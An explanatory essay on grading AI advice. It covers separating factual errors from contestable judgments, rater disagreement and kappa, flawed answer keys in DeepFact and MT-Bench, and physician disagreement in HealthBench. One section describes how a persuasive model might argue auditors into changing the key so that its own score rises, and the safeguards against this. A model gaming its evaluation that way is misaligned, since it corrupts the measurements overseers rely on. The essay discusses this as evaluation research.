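# Separating factual mistakes from contestable judgments when grading AI advice

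## What makes advice wrong rather than debatable

People ask AI systems for advice about illness, contracts, money and family, and the companies that build these systems have to grade the answers. They use the grades to measure how good a model is and to train it to produce more of what graders reward. Grading is fairly easy when a question has one known answer, but advice usually mixes statements that anyone could look up with recommendations on which competent advisers differ. A grader who treats the two alike may mark down a defensible recommendation or accept a factual error.

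Take an invented case. A tenant pays $1,500 a month and has seven months left on her lease. She starts a job in another city in six weeks, and she tells an AI system that she can't afford two rents at once. She pastes in the lease, which lets her leave early if she gives 60 days' written notice and pays a fee of two months' rent. It also allows subletting. The system's answer, also invented:

> Your lease lets you leave early with 30 days' notice and a $3,000 fee. If you give notice today, the lease will end before your new job starts. You could sublet instead, and you would probably find someone within a month, but you would owe the rent if they stopped paying. I recommend giving notice today and paying the fee, because a known cost is better than that risk.

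Those few sentences contain five different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | What a grader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The lease requires 30 days' notice | Checkable fact | Read the lease, which requires 60 |
| Notice today ends the lease before the job starts | Inference from facts | Count the days: it follows from 30 and fails with 60 |
| A subtenant would probably turn up within a month | Prediction | Ask what supports it |
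| A known cost is better than the risk of unpaid rent | Weighing of risks | Ask whether a sensible person in her position could see it that way |
| Give notice and pay the fee | Recommendation that depends on her aims | Ask whether it fits what she wants and needs |

The notice period is wrong, so the inference based on it doesn't hold. Sixty days from today is 18 days after the job starts, which means about $900 of double rent, the one thing she said she couldn't manage. A careful adviser could defend the rest of the advice, though another would tell her to sublet, since a reliable subtenant would save her the whole $3,000.

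Suppose two graders each give this answer 6 out of 10. One took off four points for the error in the notice period but liked the recommendation. The other never opened the lease and took off four points because he would have sublet. From the scores alone, a developer can't tell that one grader found an error and the other had a preference. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) argues similarly that a preference for one whole literary essay over another gives a model little information about whether the evidence, an assumption or an inference was at fault.

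### Two definitions

A factual mistake is a claim or step of reasoning that is wrong by a standard competent people share and can apply. A contestable judgment is a recommendation or assessment that competent people with the same facts can reasonably disagree about.

A prediction can be a mistake even before its outcome is known. Suppose an AI tells a tenant that she will probably find a subtenant within a month. Everyone would accept the subtenant's arrival date as the test of whether one came in time, but a grader can't apply that test on the day of grading. The grader can still check whether the forecast had any support. If the tenant had mentioned that flats in her building stand empty for half a year, the forecast would be a mistake even if she later found someone within a month.

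Treating factual claims as right or wrong and recommendations as debatable fails in both directions. Recommendations can be plainly wrong. For example, the system's argument for giving notice and paying the fee rests on a false premise. If it had told the tenant to sublet and then never to let a stranger into the flat, it would have contradicted itself. If it had told her to keep paying for the empty flat until the lease ran out, it would have ignored a need she stated. A grader can mark down all three without deciding how much risk a person should bear.

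Factual questions can be unsettled too. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) object to the common assumption that disagreement matters only in "subjective" tasks and is noise elsewhere. They point out that experts who label clinical data disagree in ways that carry information. They also imagine an evaluator who spots a subtle privacy risk in an AI's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Whether the risk exists is a factual question, and she is right about it, but a majority vote would discard her verdict.

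So a head count won't tell a grader which claims are mistakes. But Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority position merits preserving either, and this is why the definition says "reasonably". A lone dissenter needs grounds that other people can inspect. (Researchers who study AI oversight call a task without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy" and its opposite "crisp"; most advice is some of each.)

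### Why raters disagree

Disagreement among graders is often not enough to show that an answer is a matter of judgment. Work on data labelling tends to sort the causes of disagreement by where they arise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for instance, divides them among the data, the task and the annotator. For grading advice, it is more useful to sort them by what they imply about the advice, which gives at least four causes: a slip by one grader, missing context, different standards, and a question that is open in the field.

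(Some splits aren't disagreements at all. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, went back over their conflicting labels. Depending on the question, they had first given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted answers that were both true at once, the figure was at least 72% for every question.)

Slips are common even among careful people. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. A month or more later, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with no names attached. They no longer endorsed about 11% of their own. Removing those raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is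 what chance would give. The annotators still stood by many conflicting labels. However, the team had deliberately chosen sentence pairs that divided earlier annotators, so the proportions won't carry over to easier material.

This method finds labels that raters regret, which aren't always wrong. In one item, an annotator withdrew a label whose explanation two of the other three annotators found sensible. Methodologists worry more about wrong labels that raters stand by, because a second look won't expose them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater without medical knowledge who, on two occasions, marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures.

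Disagreement caused by missing context is different, because more information would end it. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental-health prompts. One said afterwards that the raters knew nothing about how isolated a user was, whom the user might consult or what the user would do next, and that all of this affects the risk. Two graders of the advice given to the tenant might likewise disagree because one assumes she has savings and the other assumes she has none.

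The same study has the clearest case of different standards. The psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising together with the rating scales, one of which covered "boundaries", roughly how clearly an answer marks the limits of what an AI can do. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4 out of 5 on this scale, and Rater C gave 163 of them a 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which reflects neither rater's view. Interviews showed that Rater C gave high marks only when the system reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the answer made no claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

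Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible, which may be slightly too strong for evidence from three people. Adding a line to the instructions about whether an explicit reminder is required would probably bring the scores together, but only by adopting one side's view. The raters would still have their reasons for differing, and those reasons make the case persuasive. The consistency of the scores proves little on its own, since the rater who is wrong about vitamin D is also consistent.

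Finally, the field may have no answer. Suppose courts in the tenant's state have ruled both ways on whether a landlord can keep the fee after immediately finding a new tenant. Two lawyers with the same file and standards could still advise her differently. In a real example from psychiatry, Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

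Taking one side of an open question doesn't make advice wrong, provided the advice doesn't present that side as settled. Where standards differ, advice can follow any that a competent practitioner could defend. Missing context is a weaker excuse than people tend to assume, because a good adviser would often have asked for it or said what the answer depended on. When a rater makes a mistake, someone has to correct the grade, but the mistake doesn't excuse any fault in the advice.

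Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. That share is uncertain because, as they concede, nobody can yet reliably separate error from other causes of disagreement.

### The graders' tools

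A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an answer. One for the tenant's case might give five points for the right notice period and two for mentioning subletting. Rubrics record where each point came from, but *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can miss aspects of quality their writers didn't anticipate.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two answers. This tends to be easier than scoring, and it lets experts consider qualities they recognise but struggle to write down. However, the choice alone doesn't show why the rater preferred that answer.

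An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It can work from a rubric. Without one, its criteria typically stay implicit, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

Developers train a reward model on human judgments, often pairwise choices, until it can score new answers, and then use its scores to train another model. If the human judgments do not distinguish errors from preferences, the reward model cannot separate them.

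Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same verdict on the same item. Developers check LLM judges in the same way, by comparing their verdicts with a human verdict that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. When the humans disagree, the choice of ground truth can greatly change the measured agreement. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

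### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

Two raters who labelled answers at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each classify the same 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, six abnormal and eleven normal, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the second 45%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the time and on "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385 of the time, a total of 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52),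 or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare, as they ideally are in advice. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), an LLM judge assessed whether each of 105 responses contained a faithful description. It agreed with the researchers on 102 of them, or 97%. But it missed all three inaccuracies because it labeled every response faithful, so its kappa works out to zero.

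Smaller gaps between raw agreement and kappa are routine. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a popular set of pairwise comparisons, and found about 85% raw agreement but a kappa near 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance may not explain the whole gap, because the raw figure excludes items that humans called ties.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish mistakes from disagreements over borderline cases, a limit that matters more here. The two obstetricians disagreed on three recordings, and kappa is 0.69 whether one of them misread the traces or all three recordings were borderline.

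### Errors first, then differences

Graders have to record more than a verdict to separate those possibilities. In September 2026, Hershcovich and colleagues proposed a way to do this when testing how well language models interpret literature. Graders first check whether a response contains identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a misattributed statement. They then record where their judgments of the rest diverge, separately assessing how well the response connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and how plausible each expert finds that interpretation.

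In a story by Karen Blixen, an elderly woman reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the new Jerusalem. One reader might connect the image with her approaching death, and another with the gentle comedy of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both readings are defensible, but one that relied on Blixen's Copenhagen having streets of gold would be wrong, because the story describes ordinary streets.

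The proposal keeps each expert's assessment and reasons instead of averaging them. When the options are mutually exclusive, each expert can divide probability among them, which distinguishes one expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. When several readings can coexist, as with Blixen, each gets its own grade. The proposal records a position's support separately from its plausibility because a position's popularity doesn't show how well it is argued.

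In the tenant's case, graders would use the first step to catch the mistaken 30-day notice period and the inference based on it. In the second step, they might all note that the system gave no reason for its forecast about subtenants. One might then put 70% on paying the fee and another 40%, and both figures would stay on the record. The order of the steps matters because correcting the notice period adds $900 to the cost of leaving, which could change the answer of someone who was close to indifferent.

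Hershcovich and colleagues present all this as a proposal whose reliability needs testing. The weak point is probably the first step, which assumes that graders agree on what an error is. Rater C might well have listed it as an error that the response didn't remind the user they were talking to an AI, while Rater A would have found no error to list.

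## Checking the factual part when the answer key may be wrong

Graders who agree on what an error is can still miss one, and so can the expert who wrote the answer they grade against. The tenant's notice period was easy to check because graders only had to look up one number in one document. Other claims in AI advice take far more work to check, for example that a drug is safe for older patients or that most courts enforce a certain clause. Graders often check such claims against an answer key, a set of labels or model answers prepared by experts. When the key is wrong, correct advice loses points, and nobody can tell from the score that this has happened.

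### Planted errors that experts missed

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured how often experts get such labels wrong. They worked with deep research reports, the long literature surveys that AI systems with web search write on request. One sentence in such a report may combine several sources, and a hard one can take hours to check. PhD students who had published in their fields wrote research questions, and AI systems answered them. Each student then checked the three reports they felt most confident about, deciding for each claim whether the literature supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open.

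Nearly a quarter of the claims were hidden tests, some true and some false. To make a false claim, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report and confirmed that the change made it wrong. They swapped the findings of two papers in one sentence and changed "about one in 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300 in another. They also made persistence the main factor in language learners' listening scores, when the study had found it to be one of several. For the true claims, they chose narrow ones that the cited source plainly backed. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

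The raters got 87 out of 143 right (60.8%). Huang and colleagues blame the length of the reports, the number of sources behind each claim and the raters' narrow expertise. In a pilot, even specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and less accurate on reports about a neighbouring branch. Raters' attention also flagged over long sessions. Adding a second rater helped less than one might hope, because raters slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

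The experts scored 60.8% on 143 tests, 120 of which were false claims written to look plausible, so their score doesn't show how often experts misjudge ordinary claims. A rater who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the experts' 56 wrong answers were planted errors they accepted, even though they were motivated specialists working on questions they had chosen themselves.

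### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues' remedy keeps the experts but gives them a different job. It works as follows:

1. Experts label the claims and give their reasons. This is the first version of the key.
2. A fact-checking model, the challenger, goes through the same claims. Wherever its verdict differs from the key, it submits that verdict with evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, in this study one of the experts, compares the challenger's case with the reasons already on file. If the challenger's case is stronger, the auditor revises the label. Otherwise the label stays.
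4. Only then do the researchers score the challenger, using the revised key.

In an ordinary test, the model would simply lose a point for every disagreement in step 2.

The team ran three audits with progressively stronger challengers. The last two used DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checker.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
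| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about a third of the experts' total time. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a plain-language account of the project, attributes the improvement to the change of task, since an auditor compares two concrete cases instead of starting from scratch as a labeller does. The results of the first audit fit that explanation. The experts were right on 80.4% of the hidden tests and the challenger alone on about 73%, so the experts did better than they would have by copying it. Some of the gain may still have come from looking at the same claims again, since no comparison group did that without a model's help.

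Auditing also misses errors that the challenger shares with the key, because it starts from disagreements between the two. The first audit missed all 16 such errors in the hidden tests.

### A persuasive model could rewrite the key

If a good enough argument can change a label, a model that argues well can raise its own score by changing the key. On 23 hidden tests in the first audit, the expert had the right answer and the challenger argued for the wrong one. The experts kept the right answer on 19 and accepted the wrong one on four. Huang and colleagues report this as 2.8% of all the hidden tests, but the share of wrong challenges to a right answer that succeeded, 17%, is more informative. These challengers were ordinary fact-checkers, and a model trained to win disputes might succeed more often. The same worry applies to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

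As a precaution, the team didn't tell auditors how good each challenger was. Auditors also knew that both the model and the earlier labels contained mistakes. There is some evidence that this kind of blinding matters. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of AI arguments with errors marked by experts, clinicians reviewed a model's answers to 319 medical questions. Before the last 170, they learned that the model did badly on questions like these. One clinician's agreement with it then fell from 69% to 58%, but the clinicians who shared the second review showed no such change.

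The hidden tests are a stronger safeguard. Their answers follow from how the researchers built the sentences, so no challenger can overturn them by argument, and falling accuracy on them would show that the key was getting worse. But most of them use altered facts, so a key that slowly drifted towards one model's view of which broad generalisations are fair could still pass.

Huang and colleagues plan to have experts re-audit the key whenever accumulated changes exceed about 5% of its labels. This matters because they want AI auditors to handle most future disputes. They publish each version of the key with a log of changes, so that people can tell which version produced a score. They also tried changing a label only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. This stricter rule raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, presumably because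 it blocked good corrections along with bad ones.

None of this fully removes a conflict of interest. The team used DeepFact-Eval to help revise the key, then used that key to rank fact-checkers. DeepFact-Eval came top with 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best rival. The team audits only fact-checkers that beat the current system on the hidden tests, so most of the rivals could not challenge any labels. This saves expert time, but it gives DeepFact-Eval an advantage of unknown size.

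### LLM judges need a correct answer to grade against

An LLM judge may have no key, or only an answer it wrote itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested how much that matters in *No Free Labels* (2025). They gave six models 200 questions, 160 on business and finance and 40 from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, and collected 1,200 responses. Three people, mostly analysts at a financial firm, marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The team left out 164 responses with no clear verdict and released the judgments as the VERDICTS dataset.

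Five of the models then acted as judges. For each question, the researchers noted whether the judge had itself answered correctly. They gave the judge either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one that humans had written or corrected. The table gives kappa for three judges choosing the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
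|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts drops from 0.78 on questions it can answer to 0.30 on questions it can't. Using its own answer as the reference lowers agreement on the latter to 0.16, because the model is grading against its own mistake. A human reference raises it to 0.83. An overall average can hide the problem if the judge can answer most of the questions. When the judges graded one response at a time, the small Qwen model with human references reached 0.63 agreement overall, compared with 0.52 for the much larger GPT-4o with its own references.

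These models date from 2024, and current ones would answer many more of the questions. But every judge has questions it can't answer, and those are often the questions where a developer most needs a reliable grade.

Whether a reference was correct mattered much more than whether a person wrote it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct closed most of the gap, so a developer with a limited budget can pay experts to check answers instead of writing them. Wrong references could be worse than none because they led judges to mark correct responses as incorrect. Answers to unrelated questions did not have that effect.

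The benefit of human references may be somewhat overstated. The people marking the responses saw the same references as the judges and were told to grade as if the reference were right, even if they spotted an error in it. Some of their agreement with the judges therefore comes from using the same reference. An undetected error in a reference could mislead both and still produce a high kappa. This is less likely here because the team verified its references before using them, but many developers don't verify theirs.

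Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 reference answers from MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference uses a valid formula but miscalculates −1 × 3 as +3, so it gives an area of zero and says the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3. Because the reference includes its working, a grader can find the sign error. If it gave only the final answer, a grader could see that a response disagreed with it, but not which was wrong.

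### Marking where the error is

Recording where an error occurs also makes it possible to check whether a grader found it. A grader can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, and a right-or-wrong verdict alone would count that as a success. Recchia and colleagues (2026) compared rejecting flawed answers with finding their flaws on several kinds of material, including arguments about whether a computer program worked. When an argument reached the wrong conclusion, the best model identified the flaw that an expert had described in 77% of cases. When an argument reached the right conclusion through bad reasoning, the figure was 40%. A single human expert scored 60% and 26%, though some of these misses may be two people describing a messy argument differently. Advice often has this second kind of fault, in which a sensible recommendation is supported by a false reason.

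For the surgery questions in FindTheFlaws, two doctors reviewed each of 2,383 sentences. A sentence counted as flawed only if both found a problem, and as "ambiguous" if just one did. A fifth of the sentences were ambiguous, and the researchers left them out when scoring models. This makes the scores cleaner, but it also discards cases where one doctor may have caught an error that the other missed.

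### Telling a model error from a key error or an open question

When a model and a key disagree, it can be hard to tell whether the model is wrong, the key is wrong, or the question has no settled answer. On 97 of the 319 medical questions in FindTheFlaws, neither of the two clinicians chose the keyed answer, although they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were simply hard, the key was wrong, or the clinicians, who had trained largely in Britain, were following different standards from those of the American exam.

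Huang and colleagues got further with SciFact, an older set of scientific claims whose labels come with the evidence behind them. Their fact-checking model disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. They first checked whether the answer key's own evidence supported its label, and in 12 cases it didn't. For example, the key marked as true the claim that the CHEK2 gene is not associated with breast cancer. The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene but left open a link for a rare mutation. For the other 17, experts compared the key's evidence with the model's without knowing which was which. They favoured the key six times and the model four times, and couldn't decide on seven.

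From this, Huang and colleagues estimate that the fact-checker's true accuracy was 94.7%, up from 84.6%. That estimate seems generous because it counts the model as right in all 12 disputes where the label was badly supported, although a label can be right even when its evidence is poor. It also divides the seven undecided cases in the same ratio as the decided ones. Only four of the 29 disputes were clearly resolved in the model's favor.

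The most useful evidence is usually the original source. The model is probably at fault if the key's source covers the whole claim and the model relied on something weaker. In one DeepFact case, the model relied on a later paper's description of an earlier one, but the expert checked the original and found the description was wrong. The key is probably at fault if its source supports only a narrower claim, as with CHEK2, or if its working contains a mistake, as with the triangle. Sometimes the claim is unclear. "Lawson was first established in 1975" is true of the Japanese company but not of the American dairy shop the brand came from, and adding two words would end the dispute.

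A question is more likely to be open when experts have seen the same evidence and can explain why they still differ. FindTheFlaws has an example from Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar. One reviewer objected to 18 questions because both sentences offered in each question broke a rule. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. More checking won't settle that, so the answer key should record the disagreement.

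DeepFact labels claims that the evidence leaves open as "inconclusive" and has a separate label for statements of opinion. But when Huang and colleagues score fact-checkers, they merge "inconclusive" with "contradictory". This is defensible for a report that states an unsettled claim as fact, since the report has gone beyond the evidence. In grading advice, merging the two labels would give an answer that takes a reasonable side on an open question the same mark as one that gets the notice period wrong.

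## HealthBench: why doctors disagree about the same answer

OpenAI grades its models' health advice on a large scale and has published enough of its doctors' verdicts to show how often the doctors disagree about the same answer. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company released HealthBench, its main public test of such answers, in 2025.

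### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. Language models produced some, and people trying to make a model fail produced others. OpenAI selected difficult ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to give each conversation its own rubric, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An LLM judge checks separately whether the answer meets each criterion, with no partial credit. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

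Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 |
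| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

An answer that does the first four things and avoids the last two earns 22 out of 22. If it invents a clinical detail, it drops to 14 out of 22, or 0.64. An answer that invents nothing but ignores her fear of needles and is too technical also gets 0.64. The answer with the invented detail contains a factual mistake, while the other has an omission and a style that some doctors might find suitable. You can see this difference in the separate verdicts but not in the total.

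HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across 3,671 of the conversations and cover behaviour such as asking for missing context or referring emergencies. OpenAI applied a criterion to a conversation only if most of the doctors who considered it thought it belonged there. But doctors who agree that a criterion belongs can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. To check its LLM judge, OpenAI had doctors grade answers against these 34 criteria, also marking each one met or not met.

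In June 2026, OpenAI was still using HealthBench, together with *HealthBench Professional*, a newer test built from tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Three or more doctors write each rubric for the newer test and settle their differences about it over three phases. This probably removes many badly chosen criteria, but it may do less to reduce disagreement over whether an answer meets a well-chosen criterion.

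### How much depends on the doctor

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, which 186 doctors gave on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer to one conversation, checked against one criterion. The doctors chose "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The doctors agreed on the other 77.5% of cases. Two doctors who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65%, so kappa is only about 0.36.

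When more than two doctors grade a case, they can split to different degrees. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore also calculate the share of pairs of doctors who disagree:

D = (2 × passes × fails) / (n × (n − 1)), where n is the number of doctors.

If two doctors pass an answer and one fails it, D is (2 × 2 × 1) / (3 × 2), or two thirds. Each doctor who passed the answer disagrees with the one who failed it, so two of the three pairs disagree. In practice the formula changes little, because 94% of cases have exactly two doctors, who either agree or disagree.

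To find out why the verdicts vary, the researchers count "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and divide the variance among possible sources. If some doctors were lenient and others strict, the share due to the doctor would be large. If answers usually met some criteria and rarely met others, the share due to the criterion would be large. The residual is the variance that neither the doctor nor the criterion explains.

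| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which doctor gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the doctor applied | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

How strict doctors are in general explains little of their disagreement. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual doctors lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Doctors differ more in how they read particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion, which would make it roughly three times as large as general strictness. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, disagreed about whether an answer must remind users that they are talking to an AI.

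Replacing a few bad criteria wouldn't reduce disagreement much either. Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagree.

About 20 points of the 81.8% residual reflect differences between answers that doctors agree about. Borgohain and Mariathas come close to misreading the whole figure as unexplained disagreement. Their model has no term for the answer itself, so if one answer mentions the signs of low blood sugar and another doesn't, and both doctors notice, the resulting difference in verdicts goes into the residual. A kappa of 0.36 means that roughly 36% of the variation lies between cases, and the rest lies between doctors looking at the same case. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 points, which leaves about 20 in the residual.

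Much disagreement remains, and it is hard to predict. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A statistical model using features such as answer length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58 at identifying disputed cases, where 0.5 is chance. A model using a numerical summary of the whole text's meaning scored 0.485. The doctors agreed on nearly all cases involving answers with very high pass rates, but this is partly circular because those pass rates come from the same verdicts.

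### Missing context and open questions

Doctors had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. More context or clearer wording would remove reducible uncertainty. Irreducible uncertainty remains even when the case is fully described, because medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these labels in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
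|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| At least some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

(The odds are the chance that doctors disagree divided by the chance that they agree. They rise from 0.15 to 0.39, although the rate of disagreement itself only about doubles.)

In the second row, the lack of a medical answer had no measurable effect on disagreement among doctors. This is surprising, because one would expect them to disagree more in those cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

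I think the likeliest explanation is that the doctors weren't deciding what the patient should do.

The doctors were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so the result doesn't show that they agree on open medical questions. Two doctors who disagree about whether a healthy woman of 80 should start taking a statin can still agree that an answer told her the evidence was uncertain. The result does suggest that rubric writers can avoid some disputes by writing criteria about how an answer handles an open question, instead of requiring it to take a particular side.

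Reducible uncertainty has a large effect on disagreement, and a second set of labels shows the same pattern. Doctors disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context and on 25.8% where it had enough. Two doctors may fill a gap with different assumptions, or disagree about whether the answer should have asked a question first. The reported comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the doctors applied, so differences in criteria could explain some of the effect. Among the parts of HealthBench, disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the one that tests whether a model asks for context. A better test, which the study didn't run, would add the missing details to the same conversations and have doctors grade new answers.

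Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. That figure measures how well the labels predict disagreement in individual cases, not how much disagreement better questions could remove. The labels predict poorly because doctors agree on 72% of cases even when context is missing. But if missing information causes the whole gap between cases with reducible uncertainty and those with none, supplying it would lower the first group's disagreement rate to the second's 13.2%. That would remove about 500 of the first group's roughly 960 disagreements, or 31% of the roughly 1,640 across all three groups.

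### Models disagree about which criteria are factual

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether doctors disagree more about criteria that require judgment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. Roughly, factual criteria are about whether a claim is right, procedural ones about whether the answer takes a certain step, and normative ones about whether the answer does something well or appropriately.

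The models agreed only moderately. Claude classed 91% of the criteria as normative, GPT 76% and Gemini 71%. Their raw agreement was 80%, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance because they all used "normative" so often. Kappa, which corrects for this, was about 0.43.

This makes it hard to separate mistakes from judgments by labelling the criteria in advance, because the labels are open to dispute. Many criteria involve both fact and judgment. In the insulin example, a grader can check whether an answer gives instructions for monitoring safety, but whether those instructions are sufficient is partly a judgment. Splitting the criterion in two would probably work better than arguing over how to label it.

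Doctors disagreed somewhat more about the criteria that the models labeled normative, but this distinction explained only about 1% of the variation. The test was weak because unreliable labels tend to hide a real relationship and there were few factual criteria to compare with the normative ones. No doctors sorted the criteria, so it is also unclear whether they would have agreed with each other more than the models did.

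### Slips, habits and real differences

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Level noise is variation in how strict people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases, which can be stable or depend on the occasion.

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describe two men who see a cardiologist about chest pain at work. One is referred for an angiogram, and the other is told he has strained a muscle. If the first man is a farmer, and the doctor refers every farmer because he once missed an important diagnosis in one, the difference would be stable pattern noise. If the doctor was running late when he saw the second man, it would be occasion noise.

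Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 2.4% attributed to the doctor as level noise and the residual as both kinds of pattern noise. Calling all of this variation noise assumes it is unwanted, but a doctor's defensible view of what a good answer should include would look the same in these statistics as the rule about farmers.

HealthBench can't separate doctors' consistent habits from momentary lapses, because no doctor graded the same case twice. Researchers have had doctors repeat their assessments of breast biopsies. In the study that Borgohain and Mariathas use for comparison, 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240, and 75.3% of their diagnoses matched those of an expert panel. In a follow-up, 49 pathologists looked at the same slides again at least nine months later.

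| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologist matched the panel | Same pathologist agreed with own earlier diagnosis | Two pathologists agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to a milk duct) | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer) | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

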